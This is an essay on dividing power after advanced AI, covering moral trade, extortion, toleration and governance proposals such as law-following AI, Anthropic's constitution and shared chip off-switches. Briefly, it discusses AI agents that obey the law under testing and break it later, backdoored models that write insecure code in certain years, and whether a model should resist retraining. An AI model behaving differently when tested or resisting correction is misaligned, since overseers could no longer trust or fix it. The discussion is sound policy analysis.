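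The best evidence that companies can be trusted is that OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra because of its own test results, before any customer could use it. Anthropic showed similar caution when it limited Claude Mythos Preview to chosen partners, who used it to repair software, and said it didn't plan to make the model generally available. In both cases, though, the company that stood to make money from the model ran the tests and decided what counted as passing. Most of OpenAI's new evaluators are studying how its models behave during training and internal use, and none of them has a vote on whether the next model is fit to release.

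## Does dividing power among different values lead to a better future?

An AI model that passed every safety test would still serve somebody's values, and people disagree about which values are right. Pluralism means preserving many values and ways of life, and giving the people who hold them enough power to protect them. Dividing the future among groups doesn't by itself improve it, since a lottery for total control could give each group as much on average. Any improvement has to come from what the groups do next, which might include learning from one another and bargaining.

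### Experiments in living

John Stuart Mill argued in *Of Individuality as One of the Elements of Well-Being*, a chapter of *On Liberty* (1859), that people learn from variety. He wrote that people are fallible and most of their truths are only half-truths, so variety in both opinions and ways of living is good until people are much better at seeing every side of a question. He wanted "different experiments of living", so that people could test the worth of a way of life by trying it, as long as they didn't injure others.

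For decades, most kibbutzim, Israel's collective farms, raised children in communal houses, where they slept apart from their parents. Many parents and people raised this way came to dislike the practice, and the kibbutzim had given it up by the end of the 1990s. Because most Israelis had never joined a kibbutz, the mistake did much less harm than it would have done as a national policy.

Experiments are less helpful when people disagree about what counts as a good result. Nearly everyone involved in the kibbutzim wanted the children to be happy, but no trial could show whether a poor and pious community is better than a rich and irreverent one. A way of life may also spread because it makes its followers strong, whatever its other merits. Some experiments, such as building an AI system that nobody can control, would affect people who never agreed to take part.

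The philosopher Robert Nozick turned a similar idea into a political scheme in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974). He doubted that any one community could be best for people as different as Wittgenstein, Elizabeth Taylor and Gandhi. In his "framework for utopia", people start whatever communities they like and try to attract members. A community can be communist or strictly religious, because anyone who dislikes it can leave. The framework suits people who want to live in their own utopia and those who hope to persuade others to join, but not those who want to force everyone into a single pattern.

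### Will people come to agree?

Pluralism would be less necessary if everyone eventually agreed about what is good. In Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025), the philosophers William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse doubt that everyone will agree.

People already agree that health, wealth and freedom are valuable, but these are useful for almost any purpose, so the agreement is weak evidence that they share final aims. Like the two kinds of utilitarian, people who support the same hospitals today might want very different universes if they had far greater power. MacAskill and Moorhouse compare moral reflection to walking. Two people who walk ten metres from the same spot are still close together, whichever directions they choose, but after a hundred miles they could be far apart.

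Some agreement also results from pressure. The Mormon Church gave up polygamy in 1890 after a long campaign by the US government. Its president announced a divine revelation, and most Mormons now disapprove of the practice. Past moral progress also owed much to people who protested and went on strike for their own rights, which farmed chickens can't do.

AI advisers could correct many factual mistakes, which would end some disputes. But politicians tend to choose advisers who share their outlook, and people might choose AI advisers the same way. People might also ignore good advice. For example, someone buying a birthday present for their partner may suspect that years of ethical reflection would persuade them to give the money to strangers instead, but few people would want to act on that conclusion.

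MacAskill and Moorhouse doubt that people will come to act on the same values, whether or not there are moral facts. If there are, the truth may be so strange that people who learn it don't act on it. If there aren't, nothing draws people who start with different values towards the same view. Even two people who want as much pleasure as possible could disagree about which experiences, in which kinds of mind, are best.

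This is a good argument against expecting complete agreement, but it depends on a very demanding standard. MacAskill once thought that, if humanity survives, the future would on average achieve less than 1% of its potential value. He now estimates 5–10%. A future that achieved 10% of its potential might still be wonderful for everyone in it.

People who hold that standard might try to seize as much power as they can for their own values. MacAskill and Moorhouse reply that this would achieve little, because someone with a billionth of the world's power who increased it a hundredfold would still have only a ten-millionth. They think that person could do more good by improving everyone's prospects, at least if many people would come to share the person's values after reflection.

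They place more hope in a minority who care about getting the answer right and can bargain with everyone else. This is a reason to spread power widely, since a larger group is more likely to include such people. If one person in a thousand has the right values, ten rulers chosen at random have about a 1% chance of including one, while ten thousand would almost certainly include several.

### How moral trade works

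Moral trade is an exchange in which groups with different values each give up what matters less to them for what matters more. *Moral Trade* (Ord, 2015) gives the example of Rebecca, who plans to give $1,000 to a gun rights charity, and Christopher, who plans to give $1,000 to a charity for gun control. The two donations would roughly cancel out, so they agree to give the combined $2,000 to Oxfam, which they both like. The deal can work even if each thinks their own side's campaigners are twice as effective as the other side's. Each would then see the original pair of donations as worth a net $500 to their own cause, so the deal is still an improvement if they think a dollar for Oxfam does more than a quarter as much good as a dollar for their cause.

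Ord notes that such trades are strikingly rare and that almost no institutions exist to arrange them. One difficulty is knowing whether the other person would have made the donation without the trade. MacAskill and Moorhouse think advanced AI could help by finding possible deals and making contracts that nobody can break.

Dividing power could produce large gains if some groups are easy to satisfy. Suppose group A has everything it wants once it controls 1% of the universe's resources, while group B wants as much as possible and is satisfied in proportion to its share. If they toss a coin for total control, each gets half of what it wants on average. If they agree that A takes 1% and B takes the rest, A gets everything it wants and B gets 99% of what it wants.

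A doesn't need to be as strong as B to get a good deal. The table shows what happens if the alternative to a deal is a contest that B is likely to win.

| B's chance of winning everything | What A can expect without a deal | The most A can get without making B worse off |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.5 | 1.0 |
| 90% | 0.1 | 1.0 |
| 99% | 0.01 | 1.0 |
| 99.9% | 0.001 | 0.1 |
| 100% | 0 | 0 |

A weak group can therefore do very well by bargaining, but a group with no power gets nothing.

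Now suppose that two groups both want all the resources in the universe, for incompatible uses. Each can expect half the resources on average from either a coin toss or an equal split, so they gain nothing by making a deal unless they dislike risk. A group that would be 71% as satisfied with half the universe as with all of it would much rather split than toss a coin. Both groups would also gain from a deal if the alternative were a war that destroyed a fifth of the resources, because each could then expect only 40% from fighting.

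Such groups could still do better if the same resources could serve both. For example, if one group wanted bliss and the other wisdom, they could create people both blissful and wise. But MacAskill and Moorhouse suspect that the best way to serve one set of values will usually be quite specific and of little use to another. Similar values can even make trade harder. Two people who want to worship different gods have less to offer each other than either has to offer an environmentalist.

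A contributor to *Better Futures discussion thread with Fin Moorhouse* describes a disagreement that may become important. Some people think a great future must be recognisably human, while others want humanity to give way to worthier successors. The contributor suggests that they might be able to compromise, with the first group keeping the solar system and AI successors taking the rest of the universe. This would be easy if the first group would be content with the solar system and merely sees a universe of AI successors as empty of value. But if it finds such a universe horrifying, it would have to accept something terrible almost everywhere in exchange for the solar system.

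### Being nice when it is cheap

Carlsmith told Patel that he is "really into being nice when it's cheap". He thinks that if you can help someone a lot while giving up very little, you should. He hopes others, including AI systems, will treat him the same way, and he thinks everyone could gain if everyone followed this rule.

Niceness matters most in the bottom rows of the table. When B is certain to win, it has no selfish reason to give A anything. But B could still give A everything A wants by giving up 1% of the universe.

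Carlsmith's hope that space has room for a great many values applies to people whose wants have a limit. He cites Ord's estimate that about twenty billion galaxies are within reach. MacAskill and Moorhouse imagine turning the Milky Way into a common-sense utopia and leaving every other galaxy to people who want as much happiness as possible. By Ord's estimate, the common-sense utopia would take up about one twenty-billionth of the reachable galaxies.

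If a hundred groups each needed 1% of all resources, kindness to all of them would use up everything, and people would have a reason to split into new groups if each one got its own share. People's wants may also grow. A very rich person might want to collect galaxies, or to have more shrines to themselves than a rival has. MacAskill and Moorhouse estimate that billionaires could earn about $800 billion a year from their wealth but give away only about $50 billion, even though spending more on themselves would make little difference to them. It may therefore be better to make a deal early, while most people would still be content with a modest share. But even an early deal would not satisfy values that prize growth for its own sake.

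### When groups threaten one another

Bargaining also makes extortion possible. Suppose Bob cares deeply about animals and Alice doesn't. She could threaten to breed and mistreat huge numbers of them unless he hands over some of his resources. Whether or not he gives in, the world is worse by his standards than it would have been without Alice.

Even rare threats could ruin an otherwise good future. Suppose that 99% of resources go to happy lives and 1% to carrying out threats. If each unit of resources used for threats does 100 times as much harm as a unit used for happy lives does good, the harm slightly outweighs all the good. Many people think terrible suffering counts for more than happiness, and it may also take fewer resources to create. Extortion would do damage even if nobody carried out a threat, because decent groups would gradually lose resources to those willing to threaten them.

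Bob could refuse ever to pay. If Alice believed him, she would have no reason to make the threat, but if she didn't, she might carry it out. Tobias Baumann, a researcher on reducing future suffering, has suggested that AI systems could deflect threats by adopting a "surrogate goal". Bob's AI system would come to care as much about preventing something harmless, such as the manufacture of a certain metal sphere, as about preventing the harm Alice threatens. Alice could then threaten to make the spheres instead, and nobody would suffer if she carried out that threat. But Bob would still lose resources whenever his system paid, and the approach would work only if Alice believed that the system cared about the spheres.

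Laws against threats might be a better solution, but MacAskill and Moorhouse think it isn't obvious that every group would accept such laws or that the laws would last. They add that they haven't studied the problem closely and that little public research exists, partly because writing about threats might encourage them. The problem of threats is probably the most serious gap in the case for bargaining. It is also a point in favour of a single authority, which would have no rivals able to threaten it.

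### Where toleration stops

In *Being nicer than Clippy*, Carlsmith imagines people whose main hobby is making paperclips. ("Clippy" is a nickname for an imaginary AI system whose only goal is to make paperclips.) These people are kind, obey the law and keep boxes of paperclips in their garages. He thinks liberals should leave them alone, as they would a neighbour with a low-value hobby. He argues that the more differences in values people accept as grounds for violence, the more they invite either constant violence or a world in which everyone has the same values.

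A community that abuses its own members is a much harder case. Nozick relied on the right to leave, but leaving can be very costly. A Hutterite colony in Canada, a religious community that owns everything in common, expelled some members for joining another church. In 1970 the Supreme Court of Canada ruled that they had no claim to any of the colony's property.

Children can't leave at all, and Nozick admitted they were a difficulty for his scheme. He wanted them to learn about other ways of life, but recognised that their parents might not want this. In 1972 the US Supreme Court let Amish parents take their children out of school at about 14. One judge, William Douglas, objected that nobody had asked most of the children what they wanted.

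Pluralism needs some protections that apply everywhere, including for those who can't leave. Privacy doesn't excuse torturing a child, and Carlsmith notes that serious abuses can justify interfering in another country. He would extend the ban on torture to digital minds that can suffer, even on somebody's home computer. A right to leave would not help a mind whose owner controls the only machine it runs on.

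Some groups might want other people to suffer. If such a group would be content with realistic characters who feel nothing, it needn't come into conflict with others. If it insists on real victims, others could pay it to stop. Paying might prevent some suffering, but it would also reward anyone who claimed to have cruel wishes, and outsiders couldn't easily tell a sadist from an extortionist. Banning the cruelty without compensation is safer. That means the common rules can't be neutral between all values, as Carlsmith accepts.

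Beings with no say in decisions depend on others who care about them. Suppose that decent treatment for all digital minds would cost the majority 0.5% of its resources, and that a minority with 2% of all resources cares deeply about those minds. The minority could pay the majority more than the treatment costs and still keep over half its wealth. This trade fails if the majority's wealth comes from working those minds hard, because the minority couldn't afford the price. The minority might also never exist, since people could design digital minds that never complain.

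Carlsmith would give some AI systems a say of their own if they matter morally and already share the world with us. He thinks if having different values were enough reason to exclude them, it would be a reason to exclude many humans too. But if every copy of a system had a vote, its owner could win an election by making a billion copies the night before.

Even a fair bargain between unequal parties can preserve an injustice. If one group has 90% of the world's resources, another has 10%, and both want as much as possible, any deal they both accept will leave their shares about the same. An unbreakable contract could then fix those shares for as long as the universe lasts. Nobody owns distant galaxies yet, so people could divide them equally without taking anything from anyone. Twenty billion galaxies would be about two and a half for each person alive today. But the richest groups would be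 the most likely to reach them first, so they would have little selfish reason to agree to an equal split.

Letting shares of power change has its own risk. In a later part of Carlsmith's story, the paperclip-makers work harder and cooperate better than everyone else, so they come to own most of the universe without breaking a law, and they fill it with paperclips. Everybody else lives safely and has plenty. Carlsmith calls this a catastrophic waste, though he says it is very different from murder and does not justify the same response. He concludes that toleration isn't enough for a good future, because people who care about love, joy and beauty also need enough power to sustain those things.

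### Who enforces the common rules?

At a minimum, the groups need rules against invasion, extortion and torture, a real right to leave, a way to represent beings who can't bargain, and a fair way to divide what nobody owns. They also need a way to change the rules, since the people who write them may be wrong. Nozick accepted that a central authority might have to stop communities from attacking one another.

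That authority is more dangerous if it doesn't need anyone's help. Suppose ten groups each have 9 units of military strength and a common enforcer has 10. The enforcer can stop any single group, but two groups acting together have 18 units and can defy it unless some of the others help the enforcer. Its need for help protects the groups from it, but also means that a violation with enough support will go unpunished. If the enforcer has 100 units, it can defeat all ten groups combined. It then no longer needs anyone's consent, so it has become a single authority, even if it was founded as something else.

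The World Trade Organization is an example of a weak enforcer. It has no police, but when one country breaks the trade rules, the organisation can authorise the injured country to raise tariffs in return. A powerful member can also disable part of the system without leaving it. The United States blocked the appointment of new appeal judges, and since December 2019 there have been too few to hear appeals.

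A commenter on *The Technology of Liberalism* argues that toleration depends on how widely a society spreads the ability to attack. Spreading wealth or productive work isn't enough, since a slave in a diamond mine can be very productive. On this view, democracy became possible once it was easy to teach a peasant to kill a knight with a gun. This fits the example of the ten groups, who are safe from their enforcer only while they can fight it. But spreading the ability to attack would be extremely dangerous if each weapon could destroy a city.

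Some rules also require much more intrusive enforcement than others. Everyone can see an invasion, so neighbours can respond to it together without watching one another's homes. Torturing a digital mind may look like any other use of a computer from the outside. Enforcing a ban on it everywhere would require access to everyone's computers, and whoever had that access could just as easily use it to search for political opponents.

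## Which checks could still work under advanced AI?

A body with access to everyone's computers could stop some terrible acts, but would itself be hard to stop. Most recent proposals for controlling advanced AI try to avoid creating such a power. Different proposals would change who owns AI companies, which technologies people build first, which instructions AI systems will follow, or how many governments must consent before the largest data centres can run.

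### Letting the whole world buy shares

Bostrom, who made much of the case for a single authority, has since written the most direct defence of existing institutions. In *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI* (2025), he proposes that companies keep developing advanced AI under government safety rules, and that people and governments everywhere be able to buy shares in them. He calls this model "basically the status quo", or something the status quo partly resembles, and says he doesn't hold it with great conviction. He intends it for the years before superintelligence and expects people to need something else after that.

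In one detailed version, a single American company sells shares on the stock market. Some shares carry one vote, others 10 or 1,000. Rival powers such as China can buy shares, perhaps up to 20% per country. The US government can still block dangerous products, but it promises not to nationalise the company, tax it punitively or force foreigners to sell. The company puts data centres in several countries so that the US government can't seize them all. Another version has several competing companies, as today.

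Bostrom's main reason is that investors already trust company law and property rights, while a new international body would be untested and might take years to set up. Powerful people who own shares have a personal reason to oppose a seizure of the company. A rival state that owns part of the leading company also has slightly less reason to race against or sabotage it.

Bostrom compares his model with a project run by the US government, which would exclude the 95.8% of people who live elsewhere. Even if every American had an equal stake in that project, the global Gini coefficient would be about 0.96. He estimates the figure for share ownership at 0.90–0.92, so his model is slightly more equal by this measure. His model would also let other countries tax their own shareholders' gains.

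The comparison is useful against the assumption that a national project would represent humanity, but we can learn little from it about control. If 1% of the shares carried 1,000 votes each and the rest carried one, the owners of that 1% would cast 91% of the votes. Bostrom would like votes to be spread widely, but he also suggests that founders might receive the shares with the most votes. Both arrangements leave out billions of people. An American with no savings would have a say in the national project but not in the company, unless a pension fund or charity held shares for them.

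Wei Dai, a computer engineer who writes about AI risk, objected in the comments on *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI* that the model would hugely reward founders and early investors for making the world less safe. He says he turned down a chance to invest in Anthropic when it was worth $1 billion. Bostrom replied that it would be wrong to confiscate what people earned under the existing rules, but that governments could tax enormous gains at higher rates, such as an extra 10% above $1 trillion. This partly answers the complaint about fairness, but it doesn't remove the incentive to take risks with other people's lives.

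Another objection is that governments can't make their promises believable. *Open Global Investment* (Algon, 2025) reports Bostrom's reply that strong demand for American bonds shows investors still expect the US to honour its commitments. But the US gains by repaying its debts because it wants to borrow again, and control of a company with superintelligent AI might be worth more to the US than all its future borrowing. The defence department's treatment of Anthropic suggests that the government can quickly turn on a company that refuses its demands.

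The promises would be dangerous if they worked too well, because they could protect a company that had become a threat to everyone else. Senators, foreign governments and pension funds would all lose money if the government acted against the company, and the legal barriers to seizure would apply just as they would to a responsible one. Bostrom sees the arrangement as a double veto, since any step would need the support of both the company and the government. This is better than letting the government decide alone, provided that a president and a chief executive don't agree to seize power together.

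Bostrom also concedes that regulation may be too slow if AI improves very fast. Much would then depend on the values and competence of whoever held the key jobs. This is a serious limit on a defence of institutions, because in the fastest scenarios people would be trusting a few individuals instead.

### What a share of the profits would pay

Shares go to people who can afford them, so other proposals would spread the profits more widely. In *The Windfall Clause*, O'Keefe, Cihon and colleagues (2020) suggest that AI companies promise to donate a large part of any extremely large profits, with the threshold set as a fraction of world output. They argue that US company law allows such a promise. The promise costs a company almost nothing today, since the company pays only if it becomes richer than any in history.

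World output is roughly $120 trillion a year, and there are about 8 billion people. This table shows what each person would receive per year if companies gave away 10% or 50% of AI profits.

| AI profits | Payment from a 10% share | Payment from a 50% share |
|---|---|---|
| 1% of today's world output | $15 | $75 |
| 10% of today's world output | $150 | $750 |
| Half of a world output ten times today's | $7,500 | $37,500 |

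An extra $150 would raise the income of someone living on $3 a day by about 14%, and by more in practice because prices are lower in poor countries. But it wouldn't replace anyone's wages. The clause could support people without work only if AI had made the world enormously richer and companies gave away a large share.

The clause binds only the companies that sign it, so a company that refused could offer investors more. A signatory could also reinvest everything and report little profit for decades while its power grew. If the promise were only a company policy, the company could drop it, as Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause. A contract that charities or governments could enforce in court would be much stronger.

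A public capital fund would own shares in companies instead of relying on a promise. It would benefit as the shares rose in value, even if the companies reinvested their profits, and it could vote. But it would have to buy early, because $1 trillion could buy 10% of companies worth $10 trillion and only 2% once they were worth $50 trillion.

Alaska has paid most of its residents a yearly dividend from an oil fund since 1982. In 2016 the governor cut the payment by about half, to roughly $1,000, and the state's supreme court upheld the cut. Giving people their own shares avoids this risk, but they may sell the shares for too little. In 1992 Russia began giving its citizens vouchers they could exchange for shares in state companies. Many sold theirs cheaply, and a few people soon owned much of Russian industry. A rule against selling the shares would prevent this, but it would also stop people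 from selling when they are sick or in debt and need the money.

None of these payments would restrain a ruler. Kuwaitis kept their incomes when the emir dissolved their parliament.

### Defence without a central authority

Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, answered Andreessen's manifesto in November 2023 by proposing d/acc, or decentralised and democratic "defensive acceleration". He agrees with Andreessen that technology has done enormous good, but he wants people to speed up the technologies that help defenders more than attackers, as long as these don't give a central authority more power. His update, *d/acc* (2025), gives examples such as clean indoor air, secure software and vaccines that any modern hospital could make from public instructions.

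He imagines a dangerous virus in 2042. Most buildings already filter their air, and people carry testers that beep when the virus is present. About 60% of people wear a mask when their tester beeps and stay at home if they are infected, and the disease disappears within two months. Nobody needs to control everyone, because an epidemic shrinks once each infected person infects fewer than one other. If each would otherwise infect three, filters might cut this to 1.5 and masks might cut it by another 40%, to 0.9, though neither measure would be enough alone.

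This reasoning fails when a single success is enough for the attacker. If people make 1,000 attempts to use a weapon that could destroy civilisation, and defences have a 99.9% chance of stopping each one, the chance that at least one succeeds is still about 63%.

Nielsen considers this possibility when he discusses recipes for ruin. Some may be dangerous only because of the order in which people invent things. A missile shield, for example, is worth much more if it comes before the missiles. Buterin's approach suits these cases well. But Nielsen also describes "dominant" recipes, which no available defence could stop. His deliberately far-fetched example is a cheap way to make a large black hole on the Earth's surface. The only protection would be to suppress the research that led to it.

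Buterin accepts much of this. He writes that if attack has the advantage, the world faces a constant risk of catastrophe, or of permanent rule by somebody who poses as its protector. He also found it especially compelling that advanced AI might arrive within a few years, before anyone has finished the defences, so he considers two ways to gain time.

His first choice is legal liability for harm. Liability could fall on users, developers and companies that offer AI as a service. He would also consider holding people liable if an AI system took over their poorly protected equipment, which would give them a reason to secure it. Hanson has proposed calculating damages as D = (M + H) × F^N, where H is the harm done, lawmakers choose M and F, and N is how many of eight warning signs, such as deception or theft by the AI system, contributed to the harm. If the harm is $10 million, M is $1 million,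 F is 2 and three signs contributed, the company owes $88 million.

Liability works only if somebody can pay, so Hanson's approach might require insurance. But Lawfare's *Proceedings of the 2025 Workshop on Law-Following AI* (2026) summarises research suggesting that insurers have done little to improve security against hacking, a similar kind of risk. Lawsuits are also a poor way to control armies, which Buterin thinks are the organisations most likely to cause a disaster with superintelligence.

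If liability weren't enough, he would want the ability to cut the world's AI computing by 90–99% for a year or two. That partly conflicts with his preference for avoiding central control.

### AI agents that refuse illegal orders

Better defences protect people from outsiders, but they do much less against a ruler who already commands the police. To restore the check that human officials provide, O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues (2025) propose in *Law-Following AI* that AI agents should refuse illegal orders and illegal ways of carrying out lawful ones. They care most about agents that work for governments.

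Human officials who break the law may go to prison, pay damages or feel ashamed. An AI agent that cares only about pleasing its boss has none of these reasons to obey the law. O'Keefe and colleagues call such systems "AI henchmen". They imagine a prison warden who punishes a disrespectful prisoner by forging a doctor's note that stops his medicine, which permanently damages his eyesight. The prisoner can sue a human warden, but the law doesn't count an AI agent as a person, so in a state with strong legal immunity he may have nobody to sue.

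They would therefore test agents before giving them government work and reject those that don't reliably follow the law, much as governments refuse to hire some people with criminal records. Courts could also cancel orders that came from henchmen. They are less sure what to require of private companies, because strict licensing could slow useful inventions and limit people's freedom.

*The Law-Following AI Framework*, a critical evaluation by Hernandez Delgado (2025), finds a precedent for the legal idea in Spanish law, which already has a kind of body that can have legal duties without being a full legal person. The technical part is harder because an agent could follow the law during tests and break it later. Models trained to write insecure code only in certain years showed that this kind of switch is possible. If the executive branch also designs the tests, a president who wants AI henchmen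 can approve agents that would serve as them.

O'Keefe and colleagues defend using the law as the standard, even though many laws are bad, because voters have some influence over the law, while a company would have to choose moral principles for everyone. They add that laws are usually more precise than moral principles and that courts can settle disputes about them. These are good reasons in a working democracy, but they are weakest during a seizure of power. In March 1933 the German parliament passed the Enabling Act, which let Hitler's government make laws by itself. The government had already arrested many opposition members, and stormtroopers stood in the chamber during the vote. A law-following AI would have had to decide whether the act was valid, and if it decided yes, it would have obeyed almost any order the government gave afterwards.

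O'Keefe and colleagues quote a suggestion that military AI could take no part in constitutional crises and leave them to human soldiers. This would preserve the check that defeated the Soviet coup plotters in 1991, but only if the army still had enough human soldiers to affect the outcome.

The opposite danger is what Lawfare calls "perfect enforcement". Societies have often learned that a law was wrong from the people who broke it. Sex between men was illegal in England until 1967, and many of the people who helped change opinion had broken the law for years. If AI agents did most of the work and refused to help with any offence, however small, such people would find it much harder to live as they wished. O'Keefe and colleagues reduce this problem by focusing on core constitutional and criminal law.

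### Refusing the company that made it

In January 2026, Anthropic published a constitution for Claude, which describes how the company wants the model to behave and is used in training. Carlsmith helped write it. In it, Anthropic asks Claude to refuse to help any person or group seize illegitimate power, even if the request comes from Anthropic, and compares this to a soldier refusing to fire on peaceful protesters.

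The clause covers legitimacy as well as legality, so it could apply to something like the Enabling Act. Claude is supposed to consider whether people are gaining power by a fair process, whether courts, elections or the press can still restrain them, and whether they are acting openly. But the model has to judge all this itself, often from a small part of the evidence. A plotter could divide the work into thousands of tasks that each look harmless, such as writing a staff rota or mapping a building.

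Anthropic writes the constitution, runs the training and decides when to change either. Outsiders can read the text but can't tell from it whether the training worked. The constitution doesn't fully cover some models Anthropic trains for specialised uses. A plotter could also buy another company's model.

Retraining is a deeper problem, because Claude can refuse to help a corrupt chief executive but isn't supposed to stop that person from training a more obedient version. Under the constitution, Claude should not undermine people's ability to correct it, since a model with mistaken values would otherwise be impossible to fix. A model that resisted retraining would be a better check on its owners, but it would also be more dangerous to everyone if its judgment were wrong.

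The check therefore depends on the people who control training. A company could require several people from different teams to approve any change to a model's loyalties, keep a record that nobody can erase, and give outside evaluators the right to compare each new model with the published rules. METR's access to Anthropic might be a start. These measures would slow some training and expose some trade secrets, and they would fail if somebody stole the model and retrained it elsewhere.

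### Who can turn the machines off?

Buterin's plan for a pause would put a chip in every large AI computer, but not in ordinary laptops. The chip would let the computer run only if it received three signatures a week, each from a different international body, at least one of them with no links to the military. The same signatures would work for all these computers, so nobody could secretly keep an army's computers running during a pause.

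Bostrom suggests a similar device to protect foreign investors if the US tried to seize an AI company. Several countries would hold keys, and the data centres would stop if enough of those countries (two-thirds in his example) withheld their signals.

The risk of a wrongful shutdown depends heavily on how many refusals it takes to stop the machines. Suppose each of three bodies has a 5% chance a year of withholding its signature for a bad reason, such as blackmail. If one refusal is enough, as in Buterin's design, the chance of a wrongful shutdown is about 14% a year. If it takes two, the chance falls to about 0.7%, but a government that wants to keep a dangerous system running then needs to win over only two of the three bodies. A wrongful shutdown could kill people if hospitals and power stations depended on AI by then.

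Controlling hardware is practical because very few companies make the most advanced chips, and large data centres are hard to hide. But it becomes less effective each year as the computing needed for a given level of ability falls. If that requirement fell by two-thirds a year, a system that needs 100,000 chips today would need only about 1,200 in four years. Buterin says a laptop will probably be able to do whatever a supercomputer does now in about five years, so he regards the pause and liability as temporary measures.

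Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* argues that most of the benefit would come from a joint project that has a monopoly on developing AGI and makes it harder for the leading country to become a dictatorship. It models this project on Intelsat, the consortium that built the first worldwide network of communications satellites. Member countries invested in Intelsat and had votes roughly in proportion to their stakes and use. The US dominated it at first but gradually lost influence.

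Intelsat is a good example of countries sharing a valuable technology, but it never had a monopoly, because the Soviet Union and its allies built their own system. Bostrom doubts that the US and China would give up their national efforts for a joint one. He also thinks a project with staff from many countries would struggle to keep secrets. If a joint project got a monopoly, it would be close to a single authority, so its members would need to be able to stop it.

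### Equal tools for judges, legislators and inspectors

A legislature can't supervise an executive branch that has much better AI. The US Congress got advice on technology from its own Office of Technology Assessment until it closed the office in 1995 to save money. Since then it has relied more on experts from the government, companies and universities. If AI systems wrote most regulations and military plans, members without comparable systems wouldn't know what to ask.

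One remedy is a law that gives courts and legislatures their own computers and technical staff, and access to any model as soon as the executive uses it. O'Keefe and colleagues note that people will probably need trusted AI systems to monitor ones they don't trust. These monitors should come from different suppliers, so that one hidden loyalty can't compromise them all. Wider access would cost money and give thieves more places to steal models from, and it wouldn't make a government obey a court.

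Agreements between countries need inspection too. In 1987, the US and the Soviet Union signed a treaty to abolish their intermediate-range ground-launched missiles. Inspectors visited bases and watched factory gates, and by 1991 the two countries had destroyed nearly 2,700 missiles. The 1972 convention against biological weapons had no inspectors. The Soviet Union joined it and then secretly built the largest biological weapons programme in history.

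Inspectors could count AI chips and measure a data centre's electricity use, so in some respects AI is easier to monitor than germs. But the same machines can train a new model or answer customers' questions, and inspectors would have to tell which they were doing without learning commercial or military secrets. Nobody has yet shown that this works between rivals at a large scale. Even good inspection doesn't make a treaty permanent. The US left the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty in 2019 after accusing Russia of breaking it.

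### What has to come first

Most of these proposals become much harder to adopt once someone has a decisive lead.

| Proposal | Whom it binds | Main cost | What must happen beforehand |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open Global Investment | AI companies and their host governments | Makes it harder to take over a dangerous company | Governments make promises to investors before a seizure becomes tempting |
| Windfall Clause | Companies that sign | Lower returns for investors if the company succeeds | Companies sign before anyone knows which will win |
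| Public capital fund | Taxpayers, who pay for the shares | Public money at risk | The fund buys before prices soar |
| Defensive acceleration | Nobody | Years of public investment | People finish the defences before the attacks are possible |
| Law-following AI | Government agencies | Slower adoption of AI | Lawmakers act before machines replace officials |
| Limits in a model's training | One company | Some mistaken refusals | Outsiders gain a way to check the training |
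| Shared off switch | Owners of large data centres | Wrongful shutdowns | Manufacturers build the switch into new chips |
| Equal AI for courts and legislatures | The executive | Money and some security | Lawmakers secure access while the executive still needs their votes |
| Verified agreement | Countries that join | Some secrecy and speed | Rivals agree while each still fears losing |

Some of these checks support one another. Law-following agents need courts that can settle hard questions quickly, which is easier if judges have good AI. A shared off switch could give defenders time to protect hospitals and power grids. The Windfall Clause fits well with Bostrom's model, because investors would know about the payments when they bought shares.

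Some of the proposals conflict with each other. A promise never to tax AI companies heavily would rule out some of the taxes on capital that Trammell and Patel recommend. Buterin wants to publish defensive tools so that anyone can use them, but a joint project with a monopoly would have to keep much of its research secret. An army that excludes suppliers whose models might refuse an order will not buy law-following AI unless a legislature or court requires it to.

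Requiring AI agents in government to follow the law should probably come first. A single country can adopt this rule without a treaty or a new kind of chip, and human officials who could still refuse illegal orders would be there to notice if the agents obeyed such orders. Shared switches and inspections are harder because rivals have to agree to them. But several companies and at least two countries still have a realistic chance of leading, so each has a selfish reason to accept limits on whoever wins. The eventual winner will lose that reason as soon as it knows it has won.
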